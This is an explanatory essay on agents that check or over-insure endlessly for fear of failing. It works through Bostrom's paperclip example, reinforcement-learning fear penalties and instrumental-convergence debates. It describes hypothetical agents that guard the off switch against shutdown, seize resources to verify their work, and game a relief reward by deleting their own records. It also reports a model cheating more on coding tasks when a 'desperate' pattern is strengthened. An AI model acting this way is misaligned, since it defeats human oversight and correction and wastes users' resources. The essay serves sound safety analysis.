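# Over-insurance and endless checking by agents anxious about failing their objective

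## What it means for an agent to be anxious about failing

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about a result, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. That result is its objective. An agent can seldom be certain that it has met its objective, and one that gives great importance to the remaining doubt may keep working long after the job is done. It may check the same work repeatedly, or add protection against mishaps that will very probably never happen. Psychologists call an extreme version of this in people compulsive checking. The concern about machines is newer and still partly theoretical.

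Suppose someone tells an agent to make 32 paperclips. The agent makes them, and as far as it can tell there are 32 clips on the table, all of the right shape. It could now stop. It could also count them again, buy spare wire in case one clip turns out to be bad, or prevent anyone from switching it off, since it cannot replace a bad clip while it is off.

The 32 paperclips come from a footnote in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a philosophy paper about the goals that very capable machines would share. Bostrom's agent has no anxiety. It keeps testing because one more test always makes success slightly more likely and uses up nothing it cares about. An agent that dreaded failure would have another reason to keep testing, and that reason may work quite differently.

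### Residual risk, checks and over-insurance

Residual risk is the agent's own estimate of the probability that it has failed or will fail, even though all seems well. Some of this risk comes from possible past mistakes, such as counting 31 clips as 32 or misreading the specification. The rest comes from what might still happen, such as a clip rusting before the customer arrives. Because the estimate is the agent's own, it can be far too high or far too low.

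A check is an action the agent takes to find out whether it has met its objective, so that it can repair any fault. Counting the clips again is a check. Buying wire is a precaution, because it makes a bad clip easier to replace but teaches the agent nothing about the clips on the table. Guarding the off switch is also a precaution, though the customer probably doesn't want it.

Over-insurance means spending more on protection against failure than the reduction in risk is worth to the person who set the task. Suppose a correct batch is worth £10 to the customer, the agent estimates a 1 per cent risk that the batch is still wrong, a recount finds nine faults in ten, and repairs cost almost nothing. The recount then saves the customer an average of 9 pence (0.9 per cent of £10), so it is worthwhile if it costs 2 pence in time and electricity. If it finds no fault, the remaining risk is about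 0.1 per cent. A second such recount would save only 0.9 pence on average and also cost 2 pence, so it would be over-insurance by about a penny. The agent may still consider it worthwhile, because its objective may not include the customer's costs.

### How a machine could have a dread signal

A dread signal is an internal penalty that grows with the agent's estimate of the risk of failure and moves it to act. The most natural place to build one is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns through trial and error. At each step the program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in total. The designer writes the rule that sets the reward, which might give 1 for a delivered batch of 32 good clips and 0 for everything else.

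Designers often add extra rewards or penalties to steer an agent toward its goal, a practice called reward shaping. Researchers call an extra reward or penalty intrinsic when the agent generates it from its own model of the world. A dread signal is an intrinsic penalty, and *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) treats fear in this way.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built something close to one. They started from a defect in programs that learn with neural networks. Such a program trains on a store of past experience. Once it plays well it has few disasters, the old ones drop out of the store, and the network forgets them and drifts back into the behaviour that caused them. The remedy was a second network, the fear model, which keeps its own lasting record of the situations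 that came just before a disaster. From that record it learns to predict the probability F that disaster lies within a set number of moves. The value that the program learns to attach to an action then becomes

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that the action leads to, and the middle term is the highest predicted reward from there on. The last term represents fear. It is the predicted probability of disaster multiplied by λ, a "fear factor" that sets how much that probability counts.

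The method worked on several Atari games in which the researchers counted every lost life as a disaster. On Asteroids the program scored higher and lost fewer lives, and the gain was largest on Freeway. The researchers also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy enters dangerous situations with probability at most ε, then learning with fear lowers the average reward by at most λε.

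That proof is less reassuring for the owner of the paperclip agent, because it holds only if the dangers are in situations that a good policy rarely reaches. An agent can steer away from a cliff, but it can't go anywhere to avoid the possibility that its batch is one clip short.

### Why a designer might want one

The paperclip agent gets no reward for straightening wire. The reward comes many steps later, if at all, and a program that begins by acting at random may hardly ever reach it. A penalty that lasts until the job is finished, and shrinks as each part gets done, rewards that step immediately. Lipton and colleagues found that their programs trained with a fear penalty tended to learn faster, which they attributed to reward shaping.

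Worry does something similar for students preparing for exams. Few enjoy the tenth past paper, but worry makes skipping it unpleasant. In *The Anxious Mind* (2018), the philosopher Charlie Kurth describes anxiety as a regulating device that counters overconfidence and habit. One of his examples is a speaker who, out of nerves, reviews a presentation once more and finds a real mistake. The psychologists Sweeny and Dooley reviewed decades of research on worry, and their explanation of why it motivates people fits a dread signal rather well. Worry is a cue that the situation calls for action, and it keeps the matter at the front of the mind, as The Highlander, a student newspaper, reported. For example, people who worry about car accidents are more likely to wear a seat belt, according to an interview in Science Friday's *Fear Not, Worrywarts, There's an Upside to Those Thoughts*.

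It is much less clear whether the extra effort helps. *Does expressive writing or an instructional intervention reduce the impacts of test anxiety in a college classroom?* summarises research showing that test-anxious students spend more time studying than their classmates and still get lower grades. *Anxiety and Performance in High-Achieving Adolescents* reports that worry predicted higher grades in four school subjects, including geometry and chemistry, but only after the researchers controlled for other kinds of anxiety. The plain correlations were negligible, some positive and some negative. So worry seems to increase effort more reliably than it improves results, which is about what one would expect if some of the effort were over-insurance.

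Designers would therefore want agents to have moderate anxiety. In the blog post *Artificial Anxiety and the problem "Mental Issues" in AI*, Aversa puts the target somewhere between recklessness and paralysis from anxiety, and concedes that nobody knows how to reach it.

### Estimate, weight and aversive state

The word "anxious" covers at least three conditions, and they call for different remedies.

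An agent may overestimate the chance of failure. Say the true chance of a fault in the batch is 0.1 per cent and the agent puts it at 10 per cent. This is a mistake of belief, and anxious people appear to make it. The review *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes a task with ambiguous stimuli that could point to either of two outcomes. Pathologically anxious and depressed participants more often took them to mean the worse one. In a model of their decisions, the bias arose during deliberation, when they were more likely to accumulate negative evidence.

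An agent may also estimate the odds correctly but put a heavy weight on failure. Suppose one agent believes the risk of a bad batch is 10 per cent, while another believes it is 0.1 per cent but counts a bad batch as a hundred times worse. Probability times weight is the same for both, so they incur the same penalty and at first behave alike. After ten thousand batches with ten faulty ones, the first agent has grounds to lower its estimate, while the second has seen the failure rate it expected and carries on as before. In the formula of Lipton and colleagues, the estimate is F and the weight is λ, and more data can correct only F.

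Anxiety may involve a stronger aversion to uncertainty rather than a heavier weight on losses. In *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017) offered 25 anxious people and 23 healthy ones many choices between a gamble and a sure thing. The anxious group was more averse to risk, meaning uncertainty about the outcome, but no more averse to loss. The sample is small, and choosing whether to gamble is very different from doubting finished work. Still, a dislike of uncertainty would give an agent a reason to check again. "Weight" may also need to be divided more finely. In *Nonlinear Probability Weighting in Depression and Anxiety*, Hagiwara, Mochizuki and colleagues (2022) modelled how people value rewards separately from how they weight probabilities.

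The remaining condition is an aversive state that demands attention. An agent that only weighs risks can note a risk of 0.1 per cent, conclude that no available action is worth taking, and turn to something else. An agent in an aversive state can do this less easily, because the signal keeps interrupting until it subsides. In *Valence and Beliefs*, Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety and the brain, compares anxiety to an itch in this respect. Quieting the signal can become a separate aim for such an agent, and it may differ from the aim of having 32 good paperclips. The intrinsic fear of the Atari programs lacks this feature. The penalty affects the values a program learns, and when acting, the program mostly just picks the move with the highest learned value.

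### Function, not feeling

"Anxiety" and "dread" here describe what a signal does inside an agent, without claiming that the agent feels anything. Research on present systems generally avoids that claim too. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for "desperate", the model cheated more often on programming tasks that it had no honest way to complete. They called such patterns functional emotions because the patterns influence behaviour, and said explicitly that this leaves open whether the model experiences anything.

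Some critics think that even the word "functional" is too generous. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, asks what it would take for these patterns to serve the functions that emotions serve in people. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear as belonging to a character in a story, so a representation of fear isn't necessarily the agent's own emotion. A dread signal requires only a quantity that rises with the agent's estimate of failure and changes what the agent does. Although nobody supposes that the program in the Atari experiments was afraid, its fear model comes close to meeting that requirement.

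### The worry, and what it depends on

If the paperclip agent had a dread signal, the signal could never fully turn off, because any count may contain a mistake and so some risk of failure always remains. Each check lowers the signal, and that relief can act as a reward, so the agent could learn to check more. When counting no longer lowers the signal by much, the agent might seek spare wire or a better camera. A person reaching for the off switch would raise the signal too, because shutdown increases the risk that a bad clip will go unrepaired. None of this requires a grand or hostile objective. Greater ability would not obviously help, because a more capable agent can think of more ways it might have failed and can command more resources to rule them out.

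This happens only if dread leads the agent to check and the checking never ends.

An agent anxious about failing might avoid checking rather than do more of it. *The Tripartite Structure of Preparation Anxiety* recounts that students who feel threatened by the prospect of failure often avoid the work or handicap themselves in advance. An agent that dreads finding a bad clip might likewise decline to look. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) penalised simulated agents whenever a threat was in view. The more valuable of two goals lay behind a corridor of lava, and the share of choices in its favour fell from 0.73 without the penalty to zero at the largest penalty. Prasad also tried to produce compulsive checking by penalising low certainty, and got less checking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because "certainty" in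 the experiment measured how decided the agent was about its next move, and an agent can be decided about that without knowing whether it made 31 clips or 32.

Checking may do no harm if it ends. One recount of the paperclips costs 2 pence and might find a fault. Checking becomes dangerous when the hundredth recount looks as worthwhile to the agent as the first. Whether that happens depends on how much each check lowers the anxiety signal, how soon the signal rises again, and what the agent has to give up to check again.

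## Why maximising the probability of success gives no natural point to stop

An agent can keep checking forever even without a dread signal, if checking has no downside for it. The simplest such agent is a probability maximiser, which always chooses the action most likely to achieve its objective. Bostrom's paperclip agent is an example. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a longer version of the argument, in which the target is a million paperclips.

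### Bostrom's argument step by step

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants by giving each outcome a number, its utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome counted according to its probability. Suppose the paperclip agent's utility is 1 if there are 32 good clips and 0 if there are not, and call the probability of success p. Its expected utility is then

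p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

For this agent, maximising expected utility just means maximising p. The electricity bill and the customer's patience don't appear in the sum.

No evidence can raise p all the way to 1. Say the agent inspects the clips and finds nothing wrong. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the batch is faulty all the same:

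P(fault | pass) = P(pass | fault) × P(fault) / P(pass)

Here "pass" means that the check found nothing wrong, and the vertical bar means "given". The result is zero only if the agent was already certain that there was no fault, or if a faulty batch could never pass. Neither is realistic, since the camera may be dirty and the agent's memory of the count may be false. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher quotes Bostrom's version of the argument, that a sensible agent would never assign failure a probability of exactly zero, because it has only uncertain perceptual evidence.

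The agent can also always act to reduce the remaining doubt. It can test the clips again and replace any bad one. If the target is a minimum, it can make more, as Bostrom's million-clip AI does. If the customer wants exactly 32, a thirty-third clip would spoil the order, so the agent has to rely on checks and repairs. Danaher considers a looser target of between 800,000 and 1.5 million clips. An agent with that target would presumably aim for the middle, where a miscount matters least, but its probability of landing inside the range would still be below 1.

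Stopping is one of the agent's options and has its own probability of success. If stopping gives a 99.9 per cent chance of success and another test gives 99.91 per cent, the agent runs the test. It would do the same if the difference were in the thirtieth decimal place, because it always picks the option with the higher probability. The gains shrink with every test, but that never makes testing worse than stopping. The agent therefore has no stopping rule, meaning no condition under which it stops checking or preparing and treats the task as finished.

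All this depends on what the agent gives up in order to test. In his footnote, Bostrom says that the agent could pursue resources without limit "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so", and that it would keep testing so long as no other action had a higher expected utility. He makes a stronger claim in *Superintelligence*, where he finds no reason for an AI to stop once it has reached its target, unless it has a special kind of motivation system or a goal that penalises sweeping effects on the world. The footnote is the safer statement because it applies only when there is no "relevant cost", meaning that the agent gives up nothing that matters to it.

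### A worked example

Suppose a new batch has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty. A check detects nine in ten faulty batches and never gives a false alarm, and the agent repairs any fault it finds. Out of 1,000 such batches, 900 would be good and 100 faulty. One check catches 90 of the faulty batches and misses ten, so 910 batches pass and 1.1 per cent of them are faulty. A second check on those 910 catches nine of the remaining ten, leaving one faulty batch among 901, or 0.11 per cent.

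The value of the next check is the chance that it will find a fault multiplied by the value of success. The last column shows this value for a batch worth £10.

| Checks passed so far | Chance that the batch is faulty | Value of the next check, as a share of the value of success | Value of the next check on a £10 batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.09 | 90 pence |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.0099 | 9.9 pence |
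| 2 | 0.11% | 0.0010 | 1.0 pence |
| 3 | 0.011% | 0.0001 | 0.1 pence |

If a check costs 0.002 of the value of success, which is 2 pence on this batch, the agent stops after two checks, because a third would cost 2 pence and be worth only 1 penny. If checks cost nothing, the agent makes the third check and every one after it.

The agent checks forever only if checks cost nothing, though. Each check is worth about a tenth of the one before, so even a tiny cost soon ends the checking. Cutting the cost a thousandfold raises the number of checks from two to five, and cutting it a billionfold raises it to eleven. All the later checks together can't remove more risk than remains. After two passes that risk is 0.11 per cent, so an agent that counts its clips forever gains only about 1.1 pence from all the checks after the second.

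Bostrom argues that the cost of safeguards might fall along with their benefits. With mature technology, an agent could build a single self-reproducing spacecraft for a one-off cost, and its descendants would gather resources from much of the observable universe. As resources kept getting cheaper, the agent might go on adding safeguards indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns. In the worked example, however, the cost of a check would have to fall about tenfold each time to keep pace with the benefit. An upfront payment that made all later checks free would remove the need for this, but after two passes it is worth making only if it comes to less than 0.11 per cent of what success is worth to the agent. A spacecraft would meet that condition only if the agent cared enormously about the clips or hardly at all about the expense.

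Impatience wouldn't end the checking either. Suppose the agent values anything that happens tomorrow half as much as if it happened today. The benefits of a check tomorrow then count for half, but so do its downsides, so a check that was worth making without the discount is still worth making with it. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to an agent that discounts the future and keeps sending out spacecraft.

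### Blind spots and escalation

The table is based on the assumption that each check catches nine tenths of the remaining faults. An agent that repeats the same check will usually catch fewer. If it has misread the specification as asking for small clips instead of large ones, it will find 32 perfect small clips each time it counts and miss the mistake.

Suppose 2 of the 10 percentage points of risk come from a misread specification, which counting can't reveal. Among the 1,000 batches, 80 have faults that a count can find and 20 follow the wrong specification. The first count catches 72 of the 80, and the second catches about seven of the remaining eight. The 20 batches that follow the wrong specification pass every count. The risk falls from 10 per cent to 3.0 after one count and 2.3 after two, then levels off near 2.2 per cent. It stays slightly above 2 per cent because the total shrinks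 to 920 as counting removes the 80 other faulty batches.

After two passes, one more count is worth 0.8 pence. Rereading the order or telephoning the customer may be worth far more, almost 20 pence if it catches nine in ten misreadings. An agent that understands the limits of its checks will therefore switch to a different check instead of repeating the same one. After the customer confirms the order, the agent may doubt its ruler, and after replacing the ruler, it may doubt its own reasoning.

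Each new doubt requires a different kind of check, and later checks will often use more resources and extend further beyond the table. Danaher reports that Bostrom imagines the AI building a huge computer to make sure that it hasn't failed in some obscure way. The AI would have little reason to do that just to recount. But if every count relies on the same flawed reasoning, a better computer may look like the only check left.

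An agent that pays for its checks still stops once no remaining kind of check is worth the price. Blind spots raise the price it is willing to pay. Without a blind spot, removing the doubt left after two passes is worth 1.1 pence on a £10 batch. With the misread specification, it is worth about 22 pence however often the agent counts, which could pay for a fairly elaborate check.

A blind spot can also make an agent stop too early. If the agent doesn't know about the misreading problem, it will put the risk at 0.11 per cent after two passes, when the true figure is about twenty times higher. An agent may also suspect a blind spot that doesn't exist and keep counting, although no amount of counting can remove the suspicion, because counting is the method it distrusts. Whether a maximiser checks too little or too much therefore depends partly on how accurate its beliefs about its own checks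 are, which has little to do with its objective.

### When a check is worth nothing

In another footnote, Bostrom gives the standard definition of the value of information. It is the expected value of the best decision the agent can make with the information, minus that of the best decision it can make without it. For the new batch, the chance of success is 0.90 if the agent ships without checking and 0.99 if it checks first and repairs what it finds. The check is therefore worth 0.09, as in the table.

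All of that 0.09 comes from the repairs. If the agent has no wire left and can't get more, the batch has a 0.90 chance of being good whether or not the agent checks it, so the check is worth nothing. As Bostrom notes, information that will never affect any decision has zero value. So the paperclip agent has a reason to recount only while it can still repair, recall or replace a bad clip.

Checks are worth something only while repair is possible, so the point where repair becomes impossible is a natural place to stop, but a weak one. The value of information is never negative, so a useless check that takes no time or resources is exactly as good as no check. The maximiser is indifferent between them, and whether it keeps checking will depend on some accident of its design, such as how it breaks ties. A capable agent will also seldom run out of remedies. Even after the lorry has left, it could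 make a new batch and send it on. The agent also has a reason to keep repair possible, which explains its interest in spare wire and the off switch.

Bostrom adds that the usual model rests on idealisations that often fail in practice, including the assumption that knowledge has no value for its own sake. An agent that wanted reassurance for its own sake would break this assumption. It might spend resources on a check that could not change anything, which a pure probability maximiser would never do.

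### Competing goals and the dangers of checking

Readers of *Superintelligence* raised practical objections soon after it came out. In *Superintelligence 12*, a thread from an online reading group on the book, one commenter remarked that nobody would pay the electricity bill for such an indecisive maximiser. Another argued that a sensibly designed mind would have many goals and would take into account the time and resources needed to obtain information. Someone replied that human minds are like that because natural selection made them messy, and that a designer starting from scratch could give a machine a single utility function.

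If the customer can cut off the power, the electricity bill will lead them to stop the agent, but the agent would have a reason to get around this external limit. Other goals give the agent its own reason to stop. Spending ten minutes recounting clips takes that time away from the next order, and that loss could be the source of the 2 pence in the worked example.

Having several goals isn't enough to prevent endless checking, however. An agent with orders for 32 clips, a box of staples and a coat hook can finish all three, and it then has three things to recheck. A goal continues to give the agent a reason to stop rechecking only if it remains unfinished, like serving a steady stream of customers, or if the checking would violate it, like leaving other people's property alone.

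One commenter in the thread proposed writing the latter kind of goal into the order by telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world. He argued that an AI that couldn't understand the part about the world couldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either. He may be right, but the agent also has to want what it understands. Danaher quotes Bostrom on a similar case, in which an AI knows exactly what its programmers meant but cares about that only as far as it serves the goal they actually wrote.

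Checking can also endanger the objective. Suppose that every recount carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of ruining the order for good, perhaps because the inspection lamp could start a fire. After two passes, another check is still worth making, since it removes a risk of about 1 in 1,000 and adds one of 1 in 2,000. After three passes, the next check would remove a risk of only 1 in 10,000, so the agent stops, even if electricity is free and it has no other goals. If the chance of ruin were 1 in 5 million, it would stop after six passes. Bostrom's condition allows for this, because doing nothing has the higher expected utility once checking does more harm than good.

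The danger probably grows with the scale of the checking. If the agent seized a data centre to run more tests, people would try to stop it. Bostrom's reasons why even an all-powerful AI might leave a technology undeveloped include that it would take resources out of proportion to its benefit and that it would threaten the AI's own internal stability. Both reasons could easily apply to a planet-sized computer for verifying paperclips.

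Human resistance may still be a poor deterrent once the clips have been made. If people respond only by switching the agent off, the clips remain and the agent loses only the chance to check them again. An agent that must produce a new batch every year has far more to lose, because being switched off could prevent all the later batches. For that agent, provoking people would very likely threaten its objective more than the possibility that it has miscounted this year's clips after a thousand recounts.

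### From "useful" to "without limit"

Bostrom uses the 32 paperclips to support a much broader claim, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that because certain means, such as resources and self-preservation, would help an agent reach almost any goal, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Two philosophers have challenged this inference.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him to get what he wants. But he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he might well fail. He argues that people who say an AI "will be incentivised" to obtain something confuse the claim that having it would be useful with the claim that seeking it would be rational. The first is easy to show, but the second depends on what seeking it would take, the risks and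 what else the agent could do. For example, after two passes, a further check would be useful to the paperclip agent whatever its price, because it might find a fault, but at 2 pence the agent doesn't make it.

Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent agent could get resources and technology at so little cost that it would pursue them anyway. He answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who predicts low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. Bostrom himself thinks an intelligent agent could want almost anything, which leaves little room for such assumptions. Gallow's answer is a good one about superintelligent agents in general, but it is weaker against the footnote, where Bostrom stipulates what the agent wants. Bostrom also concedes part of Gallow's point when he says that agents without low-cost ways of acquiring resources may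 often find them not worth acquiring.

Gallow has a counterexample of his own, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. While it is fetching the milk, stopping to improve its mind or hoard resources would only make you wait longer. But once the milk is in the fridge, checking no longer delays the delivery, and the AI can't be certain that it brought milk or found the right fridge. If it did make a mistake, late milk is presumably better than none, so it still has a reason to check. A fixed deadline would probably be better at ending the checking than a goal of finishing as soon as possible.

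He also tests the thesis formally by treating an agent's desires as a random draw from all possible ones and asking which choices those desires would tend to make rational. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each, so we can't tell which action an agent will choose just by saying it could have any goal. He finds no better than even odds that an agent with randomly drawn desires will choose to acquire resources or to protect its own survival.

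He does find a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. This bears on checking, because an agent that inspects its work and repairs the faults seems to leave less to chance than one that delivers it unchecked. The bias is slight, however, and concerns agents whose desires we know nothing about. It suggests that a tendency to check may be fairly common, but gives little indication of how long the checking would last.

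David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more concerned with how far an agent would go. He separates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will seek power, and that they will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. He uses himself as an example. He expects to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The money would be useful, but he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. By the same reasoning, showing that an agent would recount its clips doesn't establish that it would take over a power station to do so.

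In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to supply part of the missing step with mathematics. Roughly, they proved that if one shuffles which rewards belong to which situations, at least as many shufflings favour keeping options open as closing them off. A switched-off agent has no options left, so most shufflings favour staying on. Thorstad replaces the "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorem, most shufflings now favour Dreamland. Designers could then easily remove the danger by luring most agents into counting sheep, unless the agents saw that Dreamland is no better than being off. In that case, counting options would be little help in predicting what they will do.

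This clever objection to the theorem doesn't apply to Bostrom's paperclip argument, which starts from one agent with one known objective and doesn't count reward functions.

Thorstad's point about competing values is harder to dismiss. A pure maximiser of 32 paperclips has no other value to weigh against the next check, so no amount of checking is too much. Thorstad calls one form of this condition "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent gives far less weight to the disempowerment of humanity than it should. He doubts that anyone has shown that developers will build and deploy such agents.

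In the worked example, the risk after ten passed checks is about 1 in 90 billion. An agent that gave the fate of humanity even a billionth of the weight it gave the batch would not sacrifice humanity to remove that risk. With the blind spot, the risk stays at 2.2 per cent unless the agent runs some drastic check. The agent would then have to care about humanity at least a fortieth as much as about the paperclips to reject a check that sacrificed humanity. That is still very little to expect of an agent that people built to be useful to them, but an agent whose objective mentions only paperclips would not care even that much.

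To show that modern systems do have competing values, Thorstad borrows a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad gave the chatbot model GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can answer a hypothetical question correctly and still behave differently in the middle of a long task. The question was also easy, because giving people tumours is obviously wrong. An agent that spends all night recounting paperclips adds to the customer's electricity bill, but it may not break any moral rule it knows of.

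## How a dread signal changes what the agent does

A planner that wants its plan to work has a reason to avoid thinking about how the plan could fail. Steven Byrnes explains this with valence, his term for a brain signal that makes a thought attractive or unattractive. An attractive thought stays in mind and may lead to action, while the brain discards an unattractive one and looks for another.

Byrnes gives the example of someone working out how to open a coconut. They keep the idea of the open coconut in mind, and its appeal keeps them looking for a way to open it. Someone looking for flaws in a widget they designed has to keep the idea of a broken widget in mind instead. That idea is embarrassing and means more work, so they tend to put off the search or abandon it at the first excuse. Organisations often give the job of finding flaws to a "red team", a separate group whose role is to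 want the plan to fail.

An agent that planned like this would check its paperclips too little. It would need something, such as anxiety, to keep its attention on the possibility of a bad clip.

### Anxiety as forced attention

Byrnes considers a parent whose child hasn't come home by curfew. The parent imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. Byrnes thinks such parents rarely want their child to be in danger, though the coconut reasoning implies that they secretly do. He explains that anxiety controls attention directly, without making the thoughts attractive. The parent's brain still discards each horrible thought, but anxiety restricts what can replace it, so the next thought is about the same worry.

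In April 2026 Byrnes revised this account, and he now compares anxiety to the orienting reflex, which makes people turn towards a sudden loud noise. An anxious person's attention jumps to the feeling of anxiety, and each jump brings a burst of displeasure and bodily arousal. He suggests that this may happen several times a second in intense anxiety and less often in mild anxiety. The revised account leaves more room for ordinary thought between jumps. An agent that worries about its clips once an hour has time to consider whether to recount them or start the next order, but one that worries several times a second can hardly do so.

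This is Byrnes's own conjecture, but clinical psychology supports part of it. Hirsch and Mathews (2012), in *A cognitive model of pathological worry*, also trace worry to involuntary habits of attention that favour threats. In their model, however, people then help keep the worry going by deliberately attending to the threat and trying to resolve it. If that is right, the parent at the window is partly choosing to continue.

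Byrnes and a commenter on his essay disagreed about how much anxiety it takes to make someone test a plan properly. The commenter argued that anxiety works only for people who dread being deluded or publicly wrong more than almost anything else, because for them ignoring a possible flaw is worse than finding it. Byrnes thought "only" was too strong, because he is slightly anxious about publishing mistakes and believes that his writing benefits. The commenter replied that mild anxiety doesn't really work, at least for people who haven't already been through the extreme kind and calmed down, because without enough desperation they give up before finding all the important flaws.

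Both sides relied on introspection, but they used different standards. Byrnes claimed that mild anxiety helps people find some flaws, while the commenter wanted to find every important one. For a £10 batch of paperclips, the lower standard is probably right. The commenter's point about what people dread is more useful, because an agent that dreads a bad batch may prefer not to check it, whereas dreading being wrong about the batch gives it a reason to check.

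Another reader suggested that an AI might not need anxiety for this, because its designers could perhaps separate the process that imagines failures from the one that chooses plans, and evaluate thoughts differently in each. Byrnes guessed, without much confidence, that this wouldn't work. An agent often does both at once and has to divide its time between them. It therefore needs a common scale for comparing their value, though forced attention bypasses that comparison.

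### A heavier weight on failure

In a program that learns by trial and error, the designer can put dread into the reward, and different formulas lead to very different behaviour. The paperclip example illustrates four of them. The residual risk, q, starts at 10 per cent and falls roughly tenfold with each clean check. A good batch is worth 1, or £10, and each check costs c = 0.002, or 2 pence. Without dread, the agent makes two checks. The calculations assume that the agent already follows the best policy (a rule for choosing an action in every situation) for its reward. An agent still in training could behave differently.

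The simplest formula makes failure count W times as much:

expected loss = W × q + c × (number of checks)

Each check removes nine tenths of the remaining risk, so the agent keeps checking as long as 0.9 × W × q is greater than c. If W is 100, the first check is worth £90 to the agent, the second £9.90, the third £1, the fourth 10 pence and the fifth 1 penny. If each check costs 2 pence, the agent makes four.

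In this example, a hundredfold increase in dread adds only two checks, because each check is still worth about a tenth as much as the one before it. The number of checks is 1.7 plus the base-10 logarithm of W, rounded up, so even if failure counted a million times as much, the agent would stop after eight. At W = 100, the two extra checks cost the customer 4 pence and save an average of 1.1 pence, so the over-insurance is only 2.9 pence.

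The expense can be much greater when the agent has a blind spot. The phone call to rule out a misread order was worth almost 20 pence to the customer. An agent that gives failure a hundred times its proper weight would pay almost £20 for the call, about twice the value of the batch.

The weight on failure makes no difference to an agent that only maximises its probability of success. The agent has nothing else to weigh against failure, so multiplying the loss by 100 leaves its options in the same order.

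### A penalty for every minute of doubt

A designer might instead charge the agent for its doubt as time passes:

extra reward each minute = −k × q

Here k sets the strength of the dread. The fear penalty that Lipton and colleagues gave their Atari programs also applies at every step. Suppose k is 0.1 and the customer will inspect the clips in 990 minutes. A risk that the agent leaves in place counts 99 times in penalties and once as a possible failure, so the effect is close to that of a weight of 100. The agent again makes four checks.

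Unlike a heavier weight, this penalty makes the value of a check depend on when the agent makes it. Immediately after the second check, a third is worth about £1 to the agent because it lowers its dread for more than sixteen hours. Five minutes before the inspection, the same check is worth less than 2 pence, and the agent doesn't make it.

The philosopher Pruss (2021), in *behaviors that look like risk aversion*, uses timing to distinguish worry from risk aversion proper. If people avoided risks mainly because worrying is unpleasant, they would be more reluctant to take risks that resolve in the distant future, since they would worry for longer. He observes that most people are more reluctant when the risk resolves immediately. A penalty for each minute of doubt is therefore a poor general model of human caution, though waiting may still make people more cautious. *Asymmetric Anticipatory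 Emotions and Economic Preferences* models people who dread possible losses and savour possible gains while they wait for the result of a gamble. In this model, the more the dread outweighs the savouring, the less they want to gamble.

The penalty has the opposite effect if the agent can end it by declaring the task finished. Another check now keeps the task open for another minute, which costs k × q in dread as well as 2 pence. The agent checks only if

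(0.9 − k) × q > c

At k = 0.1 the agent still makes two checks. At k = 0.8 it makes one, and at k = 0.9 it ships the batch without checking it. Raising k makes the agent dread failure more, but it also makes the paperclips worse because the agent checks them less. Letting the penalty run until the customer confirms the order would remove the reward for finishing early, but it would also give the agent a reason to monitor the delivery.

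An agent may also prefer not to look because of how the penalty grows with the risk. Suppose it has run out of wire and can't repair anything. Checking a new batch finds a fault 9 per cent of the time, which raises q from 10 to 100 per cent. Otherwise, q falls to 1.1 per cent. Since q still averages 10 per cent, an agent whose penalty is proportional to q when the lorry leaves has no reason to look or to avoid looking.

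If the penalty is the square of q, the check raises the average penalty from 0.01 to 0.09. Bad news raises the penalty more than good news lowers it, so the agent would rather not check. If the penalty is the square root of q, the check lowers the average from 0.32 to 0.19. This agent would give up resources for reassurance about a batch it can't repair. Given enough wire, it would make five checks, one more than the agent that gives failure a hundred times the weight. A signal that is already strong when doubt is slight can therefore cause more checking than a very heavy weight on failure.

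### A reward for relief

Designers often reward an agent for progress, and a fall in residual risk looks like progress. A reward for relief might be

extra reward = λ × (fall in q), or 0 if q rises

where λ sets how much the relief is worth. The flaw is that the agent is paid when doubt falls but loses nothing when doubt rises. Suppose λ is 1 and a second clean check lowers the risk from 1.1 to 0.11 per cent. The agent receives relief worth 9.9 pence for a check that costs 2. If its doubt then returns to 1.1 per cent, as people's doubt may after they have checked, the agent can earn the same reward again.

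Each round leaves the agent 7.9 pence better off. After 127 rounds, it has gained more from relief than from a good batch of paperclips. The agent would keep going as long as the doubt kept returning, and it might bring the doubt back itself by shuffling the clips or deleting its record of the last count. With this formula, λ only has to exceed about a fifth for each round to be a net gain.

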